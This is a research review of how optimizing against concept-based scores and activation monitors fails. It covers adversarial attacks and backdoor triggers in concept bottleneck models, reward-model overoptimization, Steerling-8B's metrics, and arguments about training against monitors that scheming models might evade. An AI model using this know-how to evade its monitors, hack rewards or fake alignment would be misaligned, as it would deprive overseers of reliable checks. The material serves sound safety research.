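In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, an opponent evades a monitor deliberately, whereas a user who pastes in a million tokens of code may evade it by accident. The opponent may be a person who chooses the model's inputs, or the model itself, if training has given it a goal that conflicts with the monitor. A person has to work with the model as it is, but training can change a model's activations as well as the text it produces.

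Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish opponents by where their goal comes from. Some already have a conflicting goal, like the seller who wants a model to vouch for a false product claim. Others acquire one because of the regulator's incentive. This second case is a *cobra effect*, named after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A model that loses reward for a high "unsupported claim" score is an example of the second case.

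An opponent can even use the gate itself to bias what gets through. In one of their models, the regulator's score is $G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is error. The agent selects beforehand for a high value of $G_A \times X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's goal. Suppose a seller submits 50 drafts that praise a product and happen to look better supported than they are, and 50 that criticize it and look worse supported than they are. Anyone inspecting the submissions sees an even split. If the gate passes 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, 80% of what gets through praises the product.

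### When evasion pays

Research on *strategic classification*, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews, usually assumes that people change their features only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write this as a choice of new features $x'$ that maximizes

$$\gamma f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is what a favourable decision is worth, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$. Getting halfway to the threshold earns nothing, so a well-informed person either moves just past it or doesn't move at all.

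Suppose the seller's first wording scores 0.7 on "unsupported claim" and the gate passes anything under 0.3. Getting through is worth \$20 to the seller. Each 0.1 reduction in the score costs \$10 of effort divided by the seller's skill, so reaching 0.3 costs \$40 at skill 1 and \$20 at skill 2. A seller below skill 2 gives up and one above it gets through every time, so a test with an opponent of skill 1.8 would find no failures.

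A population of sellers with different costs looks smoother. In the table below, the median cost at skill 1 is still \$40, and costs are log-normal in both populations. About two-thirds of sellers have costs between \$15 and \$109 in the varied population, and between \$36 and \$44 in the uniform one.

| Skill | One seller | Share who evade, varied costs | Share who evade, nearly uniform costs |
|---|---|---|---|
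| 1 | Blocked | 24% | 0% |
| 1.8 | Blocked | 46% | 15% |
| 2.2 | Gets through | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | Gets through | 76% | 100% |

The same mechanism can produce an abrupt break or a gradual decline, depending on how alike the opponents are. Many copies of one model probably need nearly the same effort to move the score, which suggests an abrupt break. People vary more, but once one of them publishes a wording that works, everyone else needs almost no effort. With a single seller, a defence that doubles the effort needed to move the score shifts the break from skill 2 to skill 4, but the break is still abrupt.

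Gaming may be visible in the distribution of scores. At skill 2, the seller can lower any score by up to 0.4, so wordings that started between 0.3 and 0.7 all end up just under 0.3, leaving a gap above it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a jump like this remains even when changing a score is harder for some people than for others. Real data often have no such jump. Credit scores in a 2003 data set had no visible jump at 620, a common cut-off for loans. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs while teachers could adjust them during grading, and the jump disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely ended the practice. Unlike most people, the teachers knew the rule and controlled the score exactly.

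Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a *noisy response* model, in which each person aims at a slightly wrong threshold. Some overshoot and others fall short, so the jump smooths out. For a developer, a pile-up just under the threshold is strong evidence of gaming, but the lack of a pile-up is only weak evidence that nobody is gaming.

The assumption about opponents also affects how strict the gate should be. A seller of skill 3 can lower a score by as much as 0.6, so blocking the false claim would require a threshold of 0.1 or lower, and the gate would then hold back honest answers scoring between 0.1 and 0.3. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, planning for perfectly informed opponents produces the rules that burden deserving cases most. The noisy model gives a more lenient threshold.

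### Changing the concepts while the output stays the same

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of deliberate attacks on concept bottleneck models. It measured how often small changes to an image could remove a concept from the model's predictions without changing the final answer. On a knee x-ray, for example, such an attack would drastically change the bone-spur activation but leave the predicted severity of arthritis the same.

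The defence was *adversarial training*, which adds altered images with the correct concept labels to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the opponent changed. For x-rays, where concepts are graded, a change had to exceed 2 points to count.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
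| Sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Concept stage first, then joint, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal, though on the bird data an opponent still removed about a quarter to a third of the concepts. It also raised the error rate in naming the species from 19% to 27% or 28%, and the concept error rate from 13% to 18% or 19%. These increases make it hard to agree with Sinha and colleagues that the errors are similar with and without the defence. The alterations in the tests were also much like those in the training, so the results are weaker evidence about an opponent who searches in a different way.

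Sinha and colleagues attribute the weakness of joint training to spurious links between concepts and the final answer. This fits other researchers' findings on leakage, but Sinha and colleagues' own results are mixed. When the opponent tried to disturb all the x-ray concepts at once, the average change was 1.06 points in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one.

The opponent succeeded more often when larger changes were permitted, as the cost model would predict, since the change needed to manipulate a concept varies across concepts and images. On the bird images, doubling the permitted change raised the opponent's success from 65% to 99% against the ordinary joint model, but only from 23% to 31% against the best defended one. The larger changes start to become visible, which makes detection more likely.

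### Changing the output while the concepts stay the same

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) looked for altered images that changed the model's final answer but left every yes-or-no concept prediction the same. They compared this with a standard attack that targets only the final answer.

| Data set | Answer changed, concepts intact: deliberate | Answer changed, concepts intact: standard attack |
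|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Simple shapes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Simple shapes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Information leaks through the exact values of the activations, so a monitor that checks only whether each concept is above or below 0.5 would miss every case in the table.

The bird figure is the most striking but the least informative, because the models had barely learned the bird concepts. They made 15 or more mistakes on about half the images, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as random guessing. The models learned the shape concepts properly. On the shapes, an opponent who took care to leave the concepts unchanged did only about 4 points better than one who ignored them, so most of these failures required no special effort to hide.

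Together, the two studies show that an opponent can change a bottleneck model's named concepts without changing its answer, or change the answer without changing the concepts. This undermines a safety check a reviewer might naturally use, which is to trust the model when its concepts seem to explain its answer.

Whether a bottleneck makes a model more robust depends on what is measured. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, earlier studies seemed to disagree partly because some measured the final answer and others the concepts. They compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated images, making random changes rather than deliberately searching for harmful ones. On birds, the bottleneck's answer changed more often than the classifier's at every strength tested, but only the difference for images with five altered concepts was significant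 after correction for multiple comparisons. On a simpler data set of ten object classes, both kinds of model were almost perfectly stable.

### Prototypes, labels and poisoned data

Concept labels may protect a model from some kinds of manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied *prototype networks*, which classify an image by its similarity to stored pieces of training images. They replaced these pieces in a bird classifier with pieces of car photographs. In the best of three networks, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although the explanations compared birds' eyes with headlights. They also planted hidden triggers, small patches that change the diagnosis, in medical image classifiers. The triggers worked in roughly 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the network and the version, and often didn't show up in the explanation.

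Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models should resist both manipulations, because a bottleneck has no stored pieces to swap and its concepts are trained to match human labels. If the model's output lists a red wing for a blue bird, anyone can check it against the picture. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it on bottleneck models. They also wrote that nobody had yet studied hidden triggers in such models, although Lai and colleagues had done so in 2024.

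An opponent can also attack the concept labels used in training. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers an opponent who corrupts these labels in 5% of the training examples, so that a certain combination of concept values later produces an answer the opponent has chosen. The corruption lowered the models' accuracy on clean test data by only about 2 to 4 points, so an ordinary accuracy check might not raise suspicion.

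One defence groups the concepts by the similarity of their names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. A trigger spread over several groups is then much less effective.

| Data set and attack | Trigger works without the defence | Trigger works with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, simpler attack | 45% | 12% |
| Birds, stronger attack | 90% | 17% |
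| Animals, simpler attack | 48% | 14% |
| Animals, stronger attack | 64% | 9% |

The defence comes with a guarantee. If $N_y$ classifiers vote for the winning answer and $N_l$ for the runner-up, a trigger can't change the result as long as the number of concepts in it is at most

$$\frac{N_y - N_l}{2},$$

or slightly less, depending on how the system breaks ties. But the bird model had four groups, so even a unanimous vote guarantees safety only against triggers of up to two concepts, and the tested triggers had 20. The animal model had six groups and faced triggers of 17. The improvements in the table are therefore experimental results that the guarantee doesn't cover.

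The defence's results also depend on the number of groups. With four groups instead of six, the simpler attack on the animal data worked 49% of the time, about as often as with no defence. With five groups, the stronger attack worked 68% of the time. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the safe trigger size may vary between data sets and that related concepts don't always have similar names. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing the number of groups.

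### When the model is the opponent

Laboratory studies have found that models trained under pressure against an activation monitor can stop triggering it. The evasion may be only a habit that training rewarded, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment, rather than a way for the model to pursue its own goal. Such a habit should appear wherever the training conditions recur, whereas a model with a conflicting goal might evade the monitor only when it has something to gain. Under the cost model, such a model could look harmless in every test where the gain from evasion is too small to be worthwhile.

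The image experiments are a poor guide to how hard this would be. They measure what an outside opponent can do to a fixed network by adjusting pixels, and a language model's text can't change in such tiny steps.

### What a worst-case test establishes

One successful attack proves that a failure exists, but not how often users will run into it or whether ordinary training will find it. For example, when Sinha and colleagues aimed attacks at the concepts in jointly trained models, they succeeded 62% to 67% of the time. When they aimed at the final answer instead, the same kinds of concept changed only 4% of the time on digits, 1% on birds and not at all on x-rays.

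Training on a concept score falls between these cases. It optimizes the score, as the opponent does, but it needs weight changes that work across many answers, and other parts of the reward may limit it. Neither 65% nor 1% is a forecast for training. For a public-facing monitor, it matters more whether any wording gets past it, because a person who finds one can use it repeatedly.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better search might succeed. Only a proof can rule that out, and only within a stated range. Zhang and colleagues use *randomized smoothing*, in which the system classifies many noisy versions of an input and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then no change smaller than

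$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safe distance is 0.13, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.23. The distance refers to the numbers from which an image generator produces the picture, and the proof covers the majority answer, so it doesn't show that any single concept activation is stable. An opponent who can make a larger change, or one the generator can't produce, is outside the guarantee.

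## Studies of scale: more optimization and more capable models

A developer can optimize a score harder, by sampling more answers or training for longer, or apply the same amount of optimization to a more capable model. Either change could make a useful score misleading, and little can be inferred about one from evidence about the other. Researchers have carefully measured the effect of more optimization for reward models, but hardly at all for named concepts. They have tested the effect of greater capability in simulated environments and in one family of language models with named concepts built in.

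### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how true quality changes under optimization takes many judgements, and human judges are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score, which they treated as the true value.

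One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado that the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

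Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. The design treats such mistakes as correct, so Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

### The two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score $R$ closely followed one formula for the best of $n$ answers and another for reinforcement learning:

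$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true value rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains disappear. Their values differ for each method and each proxy.

For the best of $n$, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at a distance of 2, or 4 nats:

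| Answers drawn | KL divergence in nats | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

This degradation is gradual, and signs of it already appear under weak optimization. The gold score divided by the distance is $\alpha - \beta d$, which falls linearly from the start. In the example it is 0.80 for the best of 4 answers and 0.70 for the best of 10. Two exact measurements would determine both coefficients and predict the peak at 147 answers. Real measurements are noisy, so a developer would need more.

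Gao and colleagues tested this kind of forecast. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of existing runs and compared it with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after seeing complete runs.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at a distance of 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and the gold score there is 1.36. Because of the exponential, a small error in a coefficient can change the forecast substantially. If $\beta$ were actually 0.55, the peak would be at 5.1 nats, and a developer who had estimated it at 0.5 would train well past the peak.

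The gold score declines gradually, because without a KL penalty $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the score peaks at step 1,000, the formula predicts 85% of that peak at step 500, 61% at step 2,000, and a return to the starting level at about step 2,700. A developer who labelled some answers every few hundred steps would have time to stop training.

The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right near the start of training. The researchers also found no good formula for the proxy's own score. Forecasts of the true value were therefore more reliable than forecasts of the gap between the proxy's score and the true value, but forecasting the true value requires some measurements of it.

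### What changed the amount of overoptimization

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size.

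A KL penalty was less useful. It raised the proxy's score at any given distance from the starting model but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculated what would happen if developers collected new labels and retrained the proxy during optimization. If the training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the formula becomes

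$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

In the invented example, four stages would add 1.88 to the gold score of 1.36 at a distance of 2.72. This very large benefit assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and neither assumption has been tested. The benefit must also run out at some number of stages. The result also doesn't carry over simply to probes. Fel and colleagues got worse results when they kept updating their probes during training than when they used a frozen reader.

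### Which variants the curves describe

Gao and colleagues match the terms of their formulas to the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so they treat any shortfall of $\alpha$ below the proxy's slope as regressional. For example, if the proxy gained 1.25 per unit of distance and $\alpha$ were 1, the true value would at first gain 0.8 times as much as the score, similar to the constant ratio that normal errors produce. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term, and therefore the eventual decline, to extremal Goodhart. They expected the causal variant to look much like the regressional one.

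"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so it did not expect to see the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. It warns that the curves may break down once models can do this, possibly through sudden changes. The smooth curves are therefore evidence about how a weak model exploits a score, and give little reassurance about a model with its own goal.

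Later work has weakened the link between $\beta$ and the extremal variant. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the unchanged starting model writes every answer, but the crossover that Yano and colleagues described in 2026 can still lower the quality of the chosen one. A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that answers have left the range in which the score worked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a single turning point, which gives stronger support for the shape of the curve.

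Experiments with probes in 2026 showed another limit of the curves. The proxy in the 2022 design is a separate, fixed network that reads text, while a probe on the model being trained reads activations that may drift, as Wong and colleagues found. The curves are therefore a better guide to a fixed proxy than to a probe on the current model. Also, for a yes-or-no concept, the share of supported claims can't fall below zero, but the formulas let the true value fall without limit. Nobody seems to have fitted either curve to the score for a named concept.

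### A larger model optimized against the same score

Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found little sign that the larger model exploited the proxy's faults sooner. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy.

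This is evidence against a strong effect of capability, but it comes from only two model sizes, one five times the other. The comparison also keeps the proxy fixed while the optimized model grows, which a developer using a probe can do only with a frozen reader. When a probe reads the model's own activations, a larger model may be better at exploiting the probe and may also encode the concept more clearly.

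### Capability thresholds in simulated environments

Pan and colleagues found much sharper effects of capability in 2022. They trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic policy, manage blood glucose and play an Atari game, using nine faulty rewards in total. With five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell sharply as the agents' behaviour changed.

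In one traffic task, an agent controls a car that is joining a busy highway. The agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars, while the true aim is a short average journey time. Small networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because joining slows the other cars down. For example, 20 cars might be travelling at 100 km/h and have to slow to 90 km/h to let the car in. The average speed of all 21 cars would then be 90 km/h if the car joined and about 95 km/h if it stayed still, though the stopped car would never finish its journey.

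This failure combines two variants of Goodhart's law. It is causal because stopping the car raises average speed without shortening journeys. It also resembles an extremal failure because it appears only when the network is large enough to learn to stop the car. Tests on smaller networks therefore miss it, much as tests below the boundary miss an extremal failure.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. Length of training is a measure of optimization strength, so their count of five cases doesn't isolate the effect of capability. The traffic example does, because the change came with network size.

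The contrast with the two language models may come from the rewards. Average speed is a simple formula with one large loophole, which an agent either finds or doesn't. A learned reward model has many small errors, which a language model can exploit little by little. A probe is learned too, but it can also have one large fault, as the lie detectors that tracked compliance did, so it could fail gradually or all at once.

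### Named concepts inside a larger language model

None of these experiments used named concepts inside the model. The main evidence on scale for named concepts comes from Guide Labs, the company that built the 8-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model and a series of smaller ones covering three orders of magnitude of compute.

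The model has a concept layer just before the step that chooses words. At each position, the layer takes the activations $h$ and splits them into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which multiplies a direction the model learned for that concept. The second part, $\hat u$, works the same way for about three times as many concepts without names. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the first two parts don't capture. The final step is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a given word's score.

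The named activations can be wrong even though the sum is exact, because the remainder makes up any difference. The three parts still add up to the same $h$, so the model chooses the same words. During training, the system randomly switches off some of the remainder, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the remainder altogether but kept it because performance suffered too much without it.

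The concept names come from another language model, which tagged 44 million short passages and then named the clusters the team made from those tags. A smaller annotator model learned from the results and labelled the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens. These labels are therefore one step further from the intended concept than human labels would be. Another language model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted a passage, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

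### What the four metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability with four metrics. All four improved as compute grew, both in diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden words, and in ordinary models that predict the next word.

| Metric | What it measures | Standard of judgement | Change with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | How closely the named activations match a passage's labels | The annotator model's labels | Fell (better) |
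| Concept independence loss | Linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts | A calculation | Fell (better) |
| Concept contribution | How much of a word's score comes from the concepts instead of the remainder | A calculation | Rose (better) |
| Known concept alignment | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name | A language model, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Rose (better) |

The concept loss is the most relevant metric for a monitor, but its low value is hard to interpret. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is an average over all the named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test of the annotator, passages had about eight labels each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Dingeto had the same problem with rare words, which his predictors learned to call absent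 every time. Steerling-8B may still detect common concepts well, but showing this would require an AUROC or a miss rate, and neither is among the four metrics.

Concept contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together. Madsen and colleagues calculate it by averaging $(a+b)/(a+b+r)$ over many predictions, where $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the sizes of the contributions that the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder make to a word's score.

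If the remainder contributes 1, the result is 0.9 whether the named part contributes 1 and the unnamed part 8, or the reverse. A rise in the result with scale could therefore come entirely from concepts that nobody has named.

Known concept alignment measures what a concept does to the output once it is active, but a monitor depends on when the concept becomes active. An activation named "medical dosage" could promote words like "milligrams" and get a perfect score even if it is active on the wrong passages.

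The independence loss measures whether the named and unnamed parts carry overlapping information, but it doesn't measure leakage. The team tried to limit leakage by often replacing the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones during training. They phased this out in a later stage because no labels are available when the model is in use.

Madsen and colleagues took words that were unusually common in passages with a given label and asked volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well different names fitted each list. Machine-made names averaged 3.98, names written by other volunteers averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged between 2.08 and 2.72. This is fairly good evidence that the names suit their word lists, though the comparison covered only 34 concepts and the volunteers did not judge the activations.

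Shani (2026) points out in *From Found to Designed* that researchers have no common benchmark for comparing how faithful and stable the concepts are in different concept-based designs. The improvement with scale is therefore an improvement on Guide Labs' own metrics, and it can't be compared with how much other designs improve.

### Forecasting the larger model

Madsen and colleagues fitted curves to the smaller models' metrics and used the curves to predict the metrics for Steerling-8B. One set used only total compute. The other used the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately, and fitted the smaller models better.

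| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the four forecasts were close with either method, which suggests gradual change over this range. The independence loss is less reassuring because, although it was lower than the forecast from compute, it was two and a half times as high as the forecast from the other curve, which had fitted the smaller models better. The paper presents this loss as better than predicted, which is true only of the forecast from compute. The values were also measured after the later training stage, in which the team changed the independence penalty specifically to lower this loss.

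In the more detailed curves, the concept and independence losses improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more training text. A developer who wants better detection might therefore choose a different model than a developer who wants concepts that steer the output well.

### Changes during and after training

The metrics did not improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the first stage, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The team's small trial runs had given no sign of this. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two scheduled changes that coincided, hiding more of the input and replacing fewer of the model's predicted concepts. The rise is therefore weak evidence that more training alone causes a sudden change like this, but it shows that small trial runs can miss one.

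The later stages had mixed effects:

| Metric | After the first stage | After the second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Instruction training, which taught the model to answer requests, raised the independence loss by 85%, although training still penalized that loss. (The team calls this a decrease in the paper's text, but the paper's figures and explanation describe a rise.) The team tentatively suggests that concepts became harder to predict because answers contain different concepts from the requests before them. The other metrics stayed level or improved, so a developer watching only those would have missed the change.

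Another weakness appeared when the team steered the model towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the activations. After the first stage, about a third of the 72 concepts tested never became active, however strongly the team steered, and these tended to be rare. The team then added short phases that trained each concept's activation to respond when they injected its direction, and steering improved.

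Those phases are the closest this work comes to training on a concept score as a target. They raised an activation only at positions where the labels marked the concept as present, so the model couldn't get a better result by raising it elsewhere. Madsen and colleagues propose going further, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to decide, but they did not test this, and Steerling-8B's training included no reinforcement learning. Its results therefore show how named activations change as a model grows and learns its main task, but not whether those activations would remain accurate if used as rewards.

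### Combinations with little or no data

For scores with human names, the evidence on the two kinds of scale is very uneven:

| Variant | More optimization of the score | A more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Single choices, such as the best of 16 or 32 answers, but no fitted curve | Best of 16 answers, at two small sizes |
| Extremal | One partial case, the withdrawal of true claims in Goodfire's experiment | No data |
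| Causal | Several training runs with probes as rewards or penalties | One sycophancy penalty at three sizes, with no search for a threshold |
| Adversarial | Outside opponents attacking small image models | No data |

The causal row has the most evidence, but Yeung and Ramaswamy used their arithmetic probe as a reward only in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a larger model would fail sooner, later or at all. For the adversarial row, nobody has measured how a model with its own goal manages a named concept score as it becomes more capable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, but that is evidence about the model's text rather than its activations.

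Researchers could fill several of these gaps by repeating the 2022 design with a probe as the proxy and an exact check, such as the one for arithmetic, as the gold standard. They would need to run it at four or more model sizes and measure the true value throughout training. Using both a frozen reader and a probe on the current model would show whether any threshold came from the text or from a change in the encoding.

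## What researchers argue about training on concept activations

The experiments don't show how a named concept score would behave as a reward in a much larger model, so developers deciding whether to use one must rely partly on argument. Most of that argument is in blog and forum posts, and it is based on small experiments, invented examples and general principles.

### The case for keeping readings out of training

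In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly unwanted thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on techniques for inspecting how it got there, because they use those techniques to find out whether it is misbehaving. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and thinks they are right about straightforward training of language models.

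Bronson Schoen argues, in a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then its activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no further check to tell them whether the model has improved or its activations have stopped showing the problem.

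*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, by Matt MacDermott, compares the two uses with a numerical example. Suppose that 90% of a lab's training ideas produce a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights can turn a fail into a pass. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the lab discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the lab instead penalizes failure during training, gradient descent makes the tiny change to the misaligned models, and the chance stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott admits that the 10% is an intuition about gradient descent.

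Discarding models leaves only the errors the test already had, so the failure is regressional. The penalty adds a causal failure because it changes the test result without changing the model's goals. In the linear example of style and support, choosing answers and editing them differed in the same way.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on the test could still give a better result. Write $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test". Then

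$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

In MacDermott's example the right side is $9 \times 1/9$, so a model that passes the test has even odds of being aligned. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so the first factor falls to 1 and the test is useless. If the training also raises the share of aligned models to 60%, the lab still does better than the original 50%. It also avoids discarding models that fail. In the example, a lab that discards them needs five or six training runs to get one model that passes, and the post imagines runs that cost \$10 billion each.

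The algebra is right, but the post doesn't measure how much such training would raise the share of aligned models. It suggests that a model might acquire good values early, while it is too weak to fake the test, and then keep them. It also warns that some tests work on weak models but fail on capable ones, which would be an extremal failure. Running one test at successive stages of training, and checking the answers independently, would show whether that test fails this way.

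In the adversarial variant, a *scheming* model pretends to share its developers' goals. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* starts with a simple model in which training removes every schemer the monitor catches and does nothing else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training process has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 40% chance of producing a schemer the monitor would catch, and a 10% chance of producing one it would miss. After training against the monitor, the chances are 83% for an aligned model and 17% for a schemer the monitor misses. If the lab would have caught the detectable schemers before they did harm, the training has increased the more serious risk. The post concludes that, on these assumptions, developers should almost never train against such a monitor. It then adds a coefficient for how far the training generalizes to schemers the monitor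 misses, and the conclusion depends on the size of that coefficient.

### The case for studying it

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on Wong and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, thinks researchers should find out how to use readings of a model's activations in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him as arguing that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, so accepting this for outputs but forbidding it for activations without evidence is inconsistent. Activations might also let developers reward things that outputs don't reveal, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because the model is being watched.

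Schoen answers that the objection is consistent, because its purpose is to keep some detector out of training. He also thinks the burden should be on showing that a method is safe, but he expects companies to assume a useful one is safe until someone shows otherwise. Nanda replies that one way of reading activations can fail without affecting the others. If training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear one may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. He adds that, apart from misuse probes, researchers haven't yet shown that internal readings are useful for anything important, so nobody knows how much developers would lose if they stopped working.

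Both sides accept that a causal failure can ruin the probe used in training, but they disagree about how far the damage spreads. The experiments with refitted linear probes partly support Nanda, since the information usually survived, in one case in a 7-billion-parameter model. But a refitted probe needs labels and is similar to the probe it replaces. A stricter test would use several kinds of tools for reading activations, after long training and in larger models. Nanda worries more about retraining a probe regularly during training, because that could push a model towards encodings no probe can read.

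Byrnes looks for an arrangement that avoids the pressure, and uses human compassion as an example. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must be reading their beliefs and producing a reward. In his account, that reward changes what people want, while what they see and hear separately updates their beliefs. The reward therefore doesn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable.

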